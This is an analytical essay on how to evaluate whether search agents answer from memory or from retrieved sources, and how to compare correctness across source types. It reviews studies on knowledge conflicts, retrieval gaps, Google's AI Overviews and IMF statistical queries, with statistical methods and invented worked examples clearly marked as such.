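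The result depends on how far the false number is from the true one. When the researchers moved a year by two to five years, the largest Qwen model gave the year it remembered instead of the one on the page in 8.5% of cases. When they moved it by 120 to 200 years, the share was 17.6%. Small changes are the better test because they leave the page plausible, whereas a model can reasonably rely on its own knowledge when a page dates a film to 1820.

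Some answers fit neither category. In 140 cases, the largest Qwen model's answer gave the false number from the passage, added the remembered one and noted that the source seemed to be wrong. Most users would prefer this response to either of the others. Abbas and colleagues count it as relying on the passage. Excluding these cases would raise the model's share of remembered answers from 13.3% to 20.0%.

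The evaluator also has to change the fact everywhere it appears. At first, the researchers left the titles unchanged, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" said the Games took place in 2029. A model that took 2016 from the title appeared to be remembering it, which roughly doubled the measured rates of answering from memory. On the live web, the original number may also remain in search excerpts, web addresses and pages the evaluator never saw, so the test works best with a fixed library of documents.

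A model that knows a fact may still take its answer from the passages it is given, so the closed-book test alone cannot prove that an answer came from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could state the correct number without any passages in 220 cases, but when it saw the altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases. Prior knowledge still mattered, since the model kept the original number in 13.2% of the 220 cases but in only 2.9% of the 205 cases where it had not known the number.

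Abbas and colleagues also report that software for checking whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at detecting remembered answers. They attribute this to models citing passages that agree with the answers they remember. That explanation is sound for ordinary pages but doesn't fit their experiment. No altered passage agreed with a remembered number, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch.

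### Whether confirming a guess is a fault

*LiveBrowseComp* uses the term "intrinsic knowledge dependence" for guessing an answer and then searching for confirmation, and treats it as a failure. This criticism is convincing for benchmarks such as BrowseComp, whose scores mix what a model knows with how well it searches, but less so for the agents themselves. A librarian with an obscure question also starts from a hunch and looks it up. If the page confirms the hunch, the reader gets a checked answer after a short search.

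An agent can fail by sticking with a wrong guess. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the bird of an unnamed state. The clues include the height of the state's capitol, its population growth and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. Kimi K2.6 tested the clues on one state after another and correctly arrived at Idaho and the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 settled on Uttarakhand in India, reinterpreted the remaining clues to fit and answered with the Himalayan monal.

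Both agents proposed their own candidates and ran almost the same number of searches (37 and 38), but only Kimi dropped candidates that did not fit. An evaluator who finds a guess in the log should therefore check whether the agent ran a search that could have disproved it. For example, a search for "IMF April 2026 Germany growth forecast" could disprove a remembered figure of 0.9%.

### Evidence not found and evidence not used

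Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran six agents, all using models with downloadable weights, on BrowseComp-Plus with the same search tool. Accuracy ranged from 38.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 74.1% for GLM 5.1. Labels in the library mark the decisive documents, those from which the answer can be derived, so the log can be used to check whether an agent found at least one of them. A document counts as found if it appeared in the agent's search results, even if the agent never opened it.

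On 366 questions, some agents found a decisive document and others did not. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Both groups faced the same questions, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the gap.

It doesn't prove that the successful agents took their answers from the documents, though. An agent that already suspects the answer knows what to search for and is more likely to find the right page. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether good queries come from skill at writing them or from prior knowledge.

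An agent's failures can be sorted into two kinds. In a retrieval gap, the agent never found a decisive document. In a utilization gap, it found one and still failed. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the failures for five agents and 48% for Kimi K2.6. In most of them, the agent had not found any document on the right topic. Better queries could fix these failures, whereas an agent that already has the evidence needs to read and check it more carefully. Agents with similar accuracy can differ in which kind of failure is more common. Kimi K2.6 (69.2%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (68.6%) were almost equally accurate, but most of Kimi's failures were utilization gaps and most of DeepSeek's were retrieval gaps.

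An agent can show a utilization gap without misreading a page. It may have found only one of several documents it needed, or run out of room in its context window before it could answer. For Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.5, 18% to 20% of the answers marked wrong closely resembled the reference answer and differed mainly in formatting or added explanation. GPT-4o received all the relevant documents without having to search and still got 12.5% of the questions wrong.

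*LiveBrowseComp* also found that after a search returned a supporting document, the four models it examined used the evidence within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. This is compatible with the 73.8%, because an agent can come back to a document after more than three rounds and needs to use the evidence only once to get the answer right.

### Why 2.2% and 26.1% can both be right

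Liu, Zhu and colleagues interpret the 2.2% as a limit on how often agents can answer from their own knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with *LiveBrowseComp*, which reports an average closed-book score of 26.1% on questions from the same benchmark.

The main reason for the gap is that an agent with a search tool rarely leaves a remembered answer unchecked. An agent that remembers the right name searches for it, finds the decisive document and is counted among those that found the evidence. The 2.2% covers only runs in which this did not happen, so it is a poor measure of what the models know. The better comparison is the 6.2% that agents scored after the researchers removed the supporting pages.

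Scoring accounts for much of the rest. Liu, Zhu and colleagues count one attempt per question, while the 26.1% and the 6.2% count success in any of four. Suppose every attempt at every question had the same independent chance *p* of success:

chance of at least one success in four attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

A score of 26.1% then requires a *p* of only 7.3%, and a score of 6.2% requires a *p* of 1.6%. But a model tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same question, so the actual rates per attempt must be higher. For the agents without supporting pages, the rate is between 1.6% and 6.2%, a range that includes 2.2%.

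The models and instructions also differed. Three models appear in both studies, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues added three smaller ones, which probably know less. *LiveBrowseComp* included MiniMax M2.5, without which its closed-book average would be 22.5%. *LiveBrowseComp* also required closed-book models to guess, whereas Liu, Zhu and colleagues counted an agent that ended without an answer as a failure. The 366 questions leave out those for which all six agents found the evidence, and the models could probably have answered many of the omitted questions from memory.

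### How much of an answer comes from memory

Newer models seem to rely less on their own knowledge, at least when answering questions about products. In *AX is the New AEO*, Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026) asked each of seven OpenAI models 90 questions about the prices, features and setup of products from 30 businesses. The models could search the web but didn't have to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how much of each answer came from memory. The share fell from 52% for GPT-4.1 to 14% for GPT-5.6. In a larger experiment with four agent systems built on Claude and GPT models, the share was 7% to 10%.

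In the larger experiment, the judge could attribute part of an answer to memory only if nothing the agent had retrieved could have supplied it. If an agent remembered a price and then found it on the company's site, the price counted as retrieved. The 7% to 10% is therefore a minimum for the role of memory. It excludes answers that the agent remembered and then found in a source, which are the ones Wallat and colleagues worry about.

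The researchers work at ora, which ranks websites by how easily agents can read them. They argue that businesses should make their sites more readable for agents, and this advice is more persuasive if agents answer from what they fetch. That interest is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't invalidate the measurement. A large fall is plausible, since newer models search more readily for information that changes often.

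Questions about prices and product features are also more likely than most to prompt a search. Finder and colleagues note that models still answer questions about stable facts from memory in ordinary chats. Consistent with this, Amani and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-chat answered most of their varied prompts without searching.

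## Comparing correctness across the groups

Once every answer has a label, an evaluator can count the correct answers in each group. No published study seems to have compared answers based on primary sources, secondary sources and no source this way. Several studies have compared related groups, such as supported and unsupported claims, or answers with and without search. Their results are easy to misread because agents tend to search when a question is hard.

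### Supported and unsupported claims

The nearest thing to the missing comparison comes from Amani and colleagues. They had LLM judges rate individual claims from the donated conversations for factual accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, and grouped the claims by where they had found support. These are the average scores:

| Platform | Citation next to the claim | Another cited page | Uncited search result | Nothing found |
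|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Unsupported claims scored lowest on all four platforms. The gap is clear for ChatGPT and Grok, where the 95% confidence interval for unsupported claims doesn't overlap with any other group's. For Claude, the gap could be due to chance, since that interval runs from 2.51 to 4.20 and includes the averages of all the other groups.

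The three groups with support differ much less. On ChatGPT, claims supported only by an uncited search result scored almost as well as claims with a citation right beside them. A missing citation makes a claim harder to check, but in these conversations it was only a weak sign that the claim was wrong.

That pattern was less clear when Amani and colleagues sent their 1,000 shared prompts to newer models. GPT-5.3-chat's claims scored 3.47 with an adjacent citation, 2.88 with only an uncited search result and 2.60 with neither. Claims with neither also scored lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2.66) and Grok-4.3 (2.86).

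The rows of the table can't be used to rank the platforms because the researchers used a different judge model for each one: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5, Grok-3-mini and a DeepSeek chat model. They did this to avoid sending users' conversations to a competitor. Grok's high scores may only mean that its judge was lenient.

The scores also don't separate false claims from claims that are hard to check. A score of 3 means "mixed or uncertain accuracy", so a true claim may lose points if the judge can't confirm it. A judge that searches the web can more easily confirm a claim that came from a web page than one that appears on no page the agent found. Some of the gap between 3.47 and 2.84 may therefore reflect how easy the claims were to verify. The averages also don't show what percentage of claims were wrong.

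Amani and colleagues label the last group "parametric knowledge", but "nothing found" is more accurate, because some of these claims may have come from pages the researchers couldn't download or from something the user typed. The instructions for extracting claims also covered opinions and predictions, which are hard to support and to score. These cases could push the group's average up or down, so 2.84 is only a rough guide to how accurate the model's own knowledge is.

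### Why answers without search score higher

Another result from the same study seems to point the other way. On the 1,000 shared prompts, all four models scored higher for factuality when they did not search. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, averaged 4.36 without search and 3.29 with it.

The models often skip the search when they can answer from their training data, as when a user asks for the meaning of a common word rather than next week's train times. The answers given without a search therefore come from easier prompts.

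To separate the effect of searching from the difficulty of the prompts, Amani and colleagues switched search off and repeated the prompts for which each model had searched. These are the average factuality scores:

| Model | Prompts searched | With search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts not searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
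| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

The scores with search on and off come from the same prompts, so the difference between them is the effect of search. The last two columns both come from answers without search, so the difference between them shows how much harder the searched prompts were. Together they explain the raw gap:

raw gap = effect of search − difference in difficulty

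For GPT-5.3-chat, search added 0.69 points, but the searched prompts were 1.16 points harder, so the searched answers scored 0.47 points lower. Search also helped Grok (by 0.51 points) and DeepSeek (by 0.63), but their searched answers also scored lower because the prompts were harder.

Claude is the exception. With search, its answers became slightly less factual (3.29 against 3.41) and less relevant (3.72 against 3.85), but more complete (3.47 against 3.30). Perhaps the answers with search covered more and so contained more claims that could be wrong. Claude also searched for most of the prompts, probably including many that it could have answered without searching. That might explain why search helped little, but it doesn't explain why factuality fell. Grok also searched almost as often, yet it gained half a point.

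Claude's drop of 0.12 is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but that test doesn't account for errors in the judge's scores. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, came within one point of the median human score for factuality on only 67% of 30 sampled answers. The three human annotators were usually within a point of one another, but their weighted kappa was only 0.005. A small bias in the judge could explain the whole drop, but is less likely to explain the other models' gains of half a point or more.

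The experiment doesn't show how search would have affected correctness on the easy prompts. Finding out would take another run in which the models had to use search on every prompt.

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, found the same pattern with answers that are simply right or wrong. In the paper's latest results, from August 2026, four models answered 783 questions about facts from before May 2024, once with search available and once without. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 78.6% of the questions for which it chose not to search and on 74.2% of those for which it searched. With search switched off, however, its score on the searched questions fell to 35.7%:

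| Claude Haiku 4.5, 681 searched questions | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong without search | 295 | 143 |

Search corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 correct ones wrong. Kale notes that accuracy was highest without search and fell with each additional search. This is poor evidence for Kale's suggestion that unnecessary searches can do harm, although the suggestion itself is correct. Haiku was right on only 35.1% of the questions for which it searched twice, most likely because it tends to search again when the first search has failed. Haiku's counts are more reliable than those for the other three models, which don't fit the overall scores in the paper.

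Models may search for most of the hard questions and almost none of the easy ones. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about common knowledge and 200 about details from news stories of November 17 and 18, 2025. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the news questions but only two of the 200 common-knowledge questions. They got about 99% of the common-knowledge questions right without search and 83% of the news questions right with it. Without search, the two models scored only 37% and 24% on the news questions, partly because they often abstained, so the 16-point gap between the two sets does not show that search made answers less accurate.

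Logs of such models in ordinary use would contain almost no easy questions answered with search and few hard ones answered without it. No statistical correction can make up for the missing cases, so the evaluator has to switch search off and run the questions again.

### A comparison that reverses

If both groups contain some easy and some hard questions, the evaluator can compare them at each level of difficulty. In this invented example, an agent answers 200 questions, half from its own knowledge and half with search:

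| | Own knowledge | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 76 of 80 right (95%) | 20 of 20 right (100%) |
| Hard questions | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 56 of 80 right (70%) |
| All questions | 84 of 100 right (84%) | 76 of 100 right (76%) |

Answers from the model's own knowledge score eight points higher overall than answers from search, but answers from search score higher on both the easy and the hard questions. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because 80% of the answers from the model's own knowledge are to easy questions, while 80% of the answers from search are to hard ones.

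A fairer comparison gives both groups the same mix of questions. If easy and hard questions count equally, the scores are:

own knowledge = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%

search = 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%

The weights should match the mix of easy and hard questions that people will ask the agent. If 90% are easy, search scores 97%, against 89.5% without it. Search comes out ahead with any weights because it scores higher in both rows, but its lead ranges from 5 points if all questions are easy to 30 if all are hard. An evaluator should therefore publish the separate rows as well as the weighted average.

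The evaluator also needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the agent's own closed-book answers. If "easy" means that the agent can answer without search, its answers from its own knowledge will be close to 100% correct on easy questions and close to 0% on hard ones, however good its searches are. Better measures are how often other models or people answer the question correctly, or how recent the fact is.

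Even then, the groups may differ within a difficulty level. Among the hard questions, for example, the agent may use its own knowledge to answer the ones that are easiest for it. Comparing within levels removes only the differences the evaluator has measured.

If answers from primary sources are right more often than answers from secondary sources, the reason may be that questions with a public primary source are easier to settle. An official table gives last year's inflation rate, whereas only news reports may explain why a company's chief executive resigned. To test the sources themselves, an evaluator could take questions that both kinds of source answer and give the agent only the primary pages in one run and only the secondary pages in another.

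### Reporting the uncertainty

A percentage based on 30 answers is much less certain than one based on 3,000, so each should come with an interval. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, works well for small groups. For a share *p* of correct answers among *n*, its two ends are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails for the 20 easy questions that the agent answered with search in the example. The agent answered all 20 correctly, so the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which would mean the agent never makes a mistake. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

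With invented numbers, a report on 200 answers might look like this:

| Source of the answer | Correct | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 108 of 120 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| Secondary | 39 of 50 | 78% | 65% to 87% |
| Unsourced | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |

The intervals for primary and unsourced answers don't overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Those for primary and secondary answers do overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. The evaluator needs an interval for the difference itself. A method by the statistician Robert Newcombe, which combines two Wilson intervals, gives these results:

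| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Primary against unsourced | 30 points | 13 to 48 |
| Primary against secondary | 12 points | 1 to 26 |
| Secondary against unsourced | 18 points | −2 to 38 |

The confidence interval for the 12-point gap just excludes zero, while the interval for the larger 18-point gap includes it because there are only 30 unsourced answers. The evidence for the 12-point gap is still weak, because with three comparisons, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero by luck is higher than 5%.

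According to this table, the agent's answers with primary sources were correct more often than its unsourced answers, and may have been correct more often than those with secondary sources. The table doesn't show that the primary sources caused the difference, because the questions may also have differed between the groups.

The intervals also assume that the answers are independent. If the 120 primary answers were claims from only 12 reports, one misread table could make ten of them wrong, and the intervals would be too narrow. Amani and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole responses instead of single claims when calculating their intervals.

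The report should also include abstentions, because an agent can raise the share of its answers that are correct by declining hard questions. In the study by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, Mistral Small searched for 39 of the news questions and got 38 of them right (97%). It did not search for the other 152, and it abstained on 90 of those. Its accuracy on all the news questions was 42%.

### Correct and supported answers in Google's AI Overviews

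Evaluators can also combine correctness with citation support. The AI company Oumi did this for The New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches with questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions, and examined the AI Overviews. It did so in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3.

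The Times article, reprinted as Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported:

October: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) = 54%

February: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) = 40%

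| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Oumi puts the February share at 39%. Readers were less likely to get a wrong answer in February than in October, but also less likely to get a correct answer that the sources fully backed.

Support is a much stricter test than correctness. An overview counts as correct if it answers the question, but as fully supported only if the sources back every claim in it. An overview that gives the right year for a museum's opening and adds one unsupported remark about the building counts as correct but not fully supported. According to Oumi, sources supported 67% of individual claims in February. If each claim had an independent 67% chance of support, only 45% of overviews with two claims would be fully supported, and 30% of those with three.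 The share of fully supported overviews could therefore have fallen simply because Gemini 3 wrote longer ones.

Oumi also compared the claims only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, and left out overviews whose passages it couldn't locate. Support for a claim might appear elsewhere on the page. This may be one reason Xu and colleagues, who read whole pages for popular searches, found that only 11% of claims lacked support.

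Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". Google objects that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. Oumi replies that on a corrected version of SimpleQA, which Google prefers, Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original SimpleQA results.

Errors in the reference answers may have affected the accuracy figures, but they can't easily explain the fall in support, because both rounds used the same questions. The objection about typical searches is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one model got wrong during selection. The 9% error rate is therefore a poor estimate for everyday searches. The Times applied it to all Google searches to calculate that Google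 produces tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, so that figure is unreliable too. The Decoder also notes that the study doesn't show whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results.

The judges can also make mistakes. GPT-5 graded correctness, and a model Oumi built graded support. Oumi checked its own model's grades by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found few errors, but a sample that small would miss many kinds of mistake.

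The correct answers without full support may have come partly from Gemini's own knowledge. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 on its own was wrong 28% of the time, which suggests that it could answer many such questions without reading a page. Oumi couldn't test this, because it had no access to the text that Google gave the model.

### Nearby comparisons of source types

The other studies that come close to comparing primary and secondary sources mostly compare whole systems or whole subjects instead of individual answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, scored both correctness and the kind of source that systems cited on 3,772 questions about medicines. In their source score, regulatory records and research papers count 1.0, curated databases 0.7 and sites that collect other sources' data 0.5:

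| System | Source score | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no tools | 0.817 | 0.268 |
| GPT-5, no tools | 0.714 | 0.401 |
| DeepEvidence, a research agent | 0.603 | 0.461 |
| DrugClaw, graph version | 0.918 | 0.685 |

Among the first three systems, those that cited better sources gave worse answers. GPT-5 mini could not look anything up, but it could still name the US drug regulator as its source from memory. Answers therefore get credit in the source score for naming a primary source even when the system has not read it.

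DrugClaw, which retrieves records from drug databases, led on both measures, but it had an advantage. Wang and colleagues built both the system and the test, and took the reference answers from databases that DrugClaw searches. They also left out answers whose grade the software couldn't read, including about half the answers from DrugClaw's graph version.

*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) found that search led a model to recommend nursing homes with better quality ratings, but made no clear difference to its recommendations of doctors. For nursing homes, 35.8% of the citations were to government sites, mostly Medicare's official comparison site. For doctors, only 0.3% were, and the model relied on marketing and appointment-booking pages. These results fit the idea that primary sources improve answers, but nursing homes and doctors differ in many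 other ways, and the study did not trace individual recommendations to their sources.

Citing sources more often doesn't seem to make a system more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found only a weak correlation between how often six models cited a source and how often they were right (0.31, p = 0.54). Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but ranked third in accuracy at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth at 85.0%. With only six models, even a fairly strong correlation would not be statistically significant. A comparison between models also can't show whether a given model's cited answers are more accurate than its uncited ones.

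The collection by Seo and colleagues could be used to compare correctness across the groups if someone graded its answers. It already labels the cited pages by type, and 8,069 of its 112,000 answers (7.2%) have no citation.

How much of a source the agent reads may matter as much as the kind of source. *Retrieved but Not Read* reports a small experiment in which models checked outdated claims about which club an athlete plays for. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the athlete's current Wikipedia page among search results, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims. When the researchers gave it the page directly, it accepted none. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to one of 50, and for the small Qwen3-8B from 16 to 8 of 49. Wikipedia is a secondary source, so a model can do very well with one if the page is current and the model reads it.

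A primary source can be out of date. In August 2026, researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on March 1, but the model searched PayPal's website, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, with a link to an old article on the site.

### When search makes an answer worse

Search helps more often than it harms in most of these studies, but it sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In Kale's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 243 questions correctly without search, but with search it no longer answered 33 of them (14%) correctly. An agent that already knows most of the answers has more correct answers that search could overturn and fewer wrong ones that it could fix.

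Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, tools for searching the web, running code and reading files. These are its scores, with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off:

| Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, tasks that usually need tools | 4.8% | 15.2% |
| MuSiQue, questions that combine several facts | 4.0% | 10.5% |
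| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 44.9% | 39.9% |

The tools helped on questions that required facts the model didn't have, but lowered the score on GPQA, which was designed to be difficult even for people with web access. The drop on GPQA was only about ten of 198 questions, so chance may have played a part. But the larger Qwen3-32B's score also fell, from 53.5% to 47.0%.

Żywot and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In one case, the model's own knowledge included the correct value of an identifier, but a search returned a different one, and a program then calculated a wrong result from that value. In the other, the model could answer a question about an obscure historical fact without tools, but with tools it searched, found nothing and gave up. The agents in the experiment that removed all supporting pages may have lost correct answers in the same way.

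Tools hurt the larger model less when it could reason before using them. With reasoning, they lowered Qwen3-32B's GPQA score by only one point, from 61.1% to 60.1%, but the smaller model still lost 4.5 points. The smaller model scored highest, at 58.6%, when it planned first and passed tasks to separate helper agents. In that set-up it made only five tool calls on the whole test, compared with 72 when it did not plan, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding unnecessary tool calls.

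Search can raise or lower a model's accuracy depending on the search tool, so results from one tool may not hold for others. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of questions correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool. Its score fell to 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with a tool labelled DDG, presumably DuckDuckGo.

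An agent can also find the right page and still get the answer wrong. In one of the Times's examples, someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among its members, but stated there was no record of his induction. Under the labels used here, that answer counts as having a primary source even though it is wrong.

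How quickly a fact goes out of date is a better guide to whether an agent should rely on its own knowledge than how confident the agent is. A questionnaire in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks people whether a chatbot that has the right answer should keep it when an outside source disagrees. In its example, the chatbot correctly answers that New York State has 62 counties, and a source gives 72. Most people would probably want the chatbot to keep 62, but an agent can't see which answer is marked as correct. If it follows the same rule when someone asks who runs PayPal, it will give the name it learned in training and ignore the page that reports the change. Chief executives change more often than the number of counties in a state. When the agent's knowledge and a source conflict on a stable fact, the agent can look for another source with a separate origin before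 it gives up either answer.

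## Questions that name the source to be used

*StatGPT*, a set of slides from the IMF (Hurree Gobin, 2024), lists 15 places where a request for figures on US growth and inflation could lead, from Bloomberg and the World Bank to two of the IMF's own datasets. If an agent picks one of them and the evaluator would have picked another, it is hard to say that the agent made a mistake.

A question that names the source avoids this problem, because the evaluator can look up the right figure before any agent answers. The evaluator can also diagnose wrong answers more easily by comparing them with the figures in other editions and columns. However, such questions test only whether an agent can use a given source, not how well it chooses sources.

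### Two grades for each answer

Each answer to the question about German growth in the April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* gets one grade for the figure and another for the source. A complete copy of the April table on another site counts as the table itself.

| Answer | Link | Figure | Source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | April 2026 table | Right | As asked | No mistake |
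| 0.8% | Reuters story | Right | Not as asked | The agent stopped at a secondary source |
| 0.7% | April 2026 table | Wrong | As asked | It read the fourth-quarter column |
| 0.7% | IMF country page | Wrong | Not as asked | It used the July update |
| 0.9% | October 2025 table | Wrong | Not as asked | It used an older edition |
| 0.9% | April 2026 table | Wrong | As asked | It remembered the old figure or found it elsewhere, and linked to the right page |

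The answer 0.7% appears twice, and only the link shows whether the agent misread the right table or opened the wrong page. An agent that misreads tables needs a better way of reading them, while one that opens the July update needs to check which edition it has found.

Whether an answer of 0.8% with a link to Reuters should pass depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The answer is enough for a user who only needs the number. But if the instructions said to use the IMF's table, the agent didn't follow them, and an agent that does this will repeat any mistake in the news report it uses. The evaluator can publish both the share of answers with the right figure and the share that also used the specified source. An agent that can't open the April table can still give a useful answer by saying so and offering 0.8% as Reuters' account of the IMF forecast. Evaluators should note such answers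 separately, because the reader knows where the figure came from.

The method works only if the figures differ between editions. If the IMF had forecast 0.8% in both October and April, an agent that used the old edition would still get full marks for the figure. Evaluators should therefore choose figures that changed, and write down in advance the wrong figures an agent is likely to give. Naming the edition by date also helps, because "the latest edition" refers to a different edition after each release.

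### ChatGPT and the *World Economic Outlook*

IMF staff have run a test of this kind. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates in the G7, a group of seven large economies, for each year from 2018 to 2025. The prompt told it to take the data from the latest issue of the *World Economic Outlook*. The economics blog Conversable Economist gives the results of 25 runs:

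| How they entered the prompt | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Each time in a new conversation | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication uploaded | 5 | 14% |

These percentages probably refer to single figures, of which each table has 56 (seven countries and eight years). They can't be shares of whole tables, because shares of ten tables would be multiples of 10% and shares of five would be multiples of 20%. This reading makes the result a little less bad for someone who needs one number, but a table with mostly wrong figures is useless.

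The 17% is the most informative of the three results. When the same prompt is repeated ten times in one conversation, the model's earlier answers are in its context, and it may repeat them, right or wrong. The 34% and the 14% therefore each describe a single conversation, and the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

The model scored low even with the publication uploaded, when it no longer had to find the right source, so its mistakes must have come from how it used the document. It may have received only parts of a long file, lost track of the columns when the software turned the tables into plain text, or relied on its own knowledge. The test can't separate these explanations, but an evaluator could by uploading only the page with the table and then changing a figure on it.

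Tebrake and colleagues describe the wrong figures as "dangerously 'reasonable'", meaning close enough to the truth for a reader to accept them. Some may have been real figures from another edition or institution.

Statistical offices revise past growth rates, often by only 0.1 percentage points. Strict grading treats an error that small the same as an invented number. Evaluators can tell a model that opens old files from one that makes numbers up by recording how far off each figure is and whether it matches another edition.

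### Letting the database supply the number

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes the IMF's remedy, also called StatGPT, which takes figures from the database of the organisation that holds them rather than from the language model. The model translates the user's question into a query in SDMX, a standard format for requesting official statistics. The software sends the query to the database, and a model uses the figure it returns to write the answer.

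For the German question, the query would have to specify the April 2026 edition, Germany, annual growth in real GDP, and the year 2026. The database would return 0.8%. The model would not have to find the right row in a long document and would have no gap to fill from its own knowledge.

According to Tebrake and colleagues, this retrieves the exact published figure "every time". That is a fair description of a database, but which figure it returns depends on the query. If the model queries growth between fourth quarters, the database will return 0.7%. If the query leaves out the edition, the database may return the newest forecast, which is the October figure of 1.3%. The final model could also copy the figure incorrectly, though that is less likely with one number than with a table of 56.

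Even so, mistakes are much easier to find. The query records the dataset, country, indicator and year, so an evaluator can compare it with the question without guessing where a figure came from.

StatGPT can get data only from organisations that let software query it, and it needs precise descriptions of each dataset to choose between similar ones. In July 2025 it had no connection to either of the two British data services that the Market Research Society wanted it to use, and the society had seen only demonstrations. Tebrake and colleagues suggest that people who use an ordinary chatbot start with a prompt about the general subject, then settle on a dataset, and then ask for the figure.

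### When the question doesn't name the source

The Market Research Society, a British professional body, ran a small trial of its own on June 4 and 5, 2025. It asked chatbots and search tools for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. The society took the current figures of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) as correct, but its prompt did not mention the ONS. These are some of the answers:

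| Source of the figures | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, current page | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first try | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second try | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Google's search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 13.2% or 3.7% |

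Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* reports that only one system gave the right answer at the first attempt. The other systems' answers were wrong in quite different ways.

ChatGPT took its figures from an old ONS page that is still online. The ONS has since revised the first two quarters by 0.1 points each. The old and new pages have almost the same address, and the clearest sign that a page is the old one is that its data end in 2018. ChatGPT used the right institution's figures but an outdated edition of them, much like an agent that reports the IMF's October 2025 forecast.

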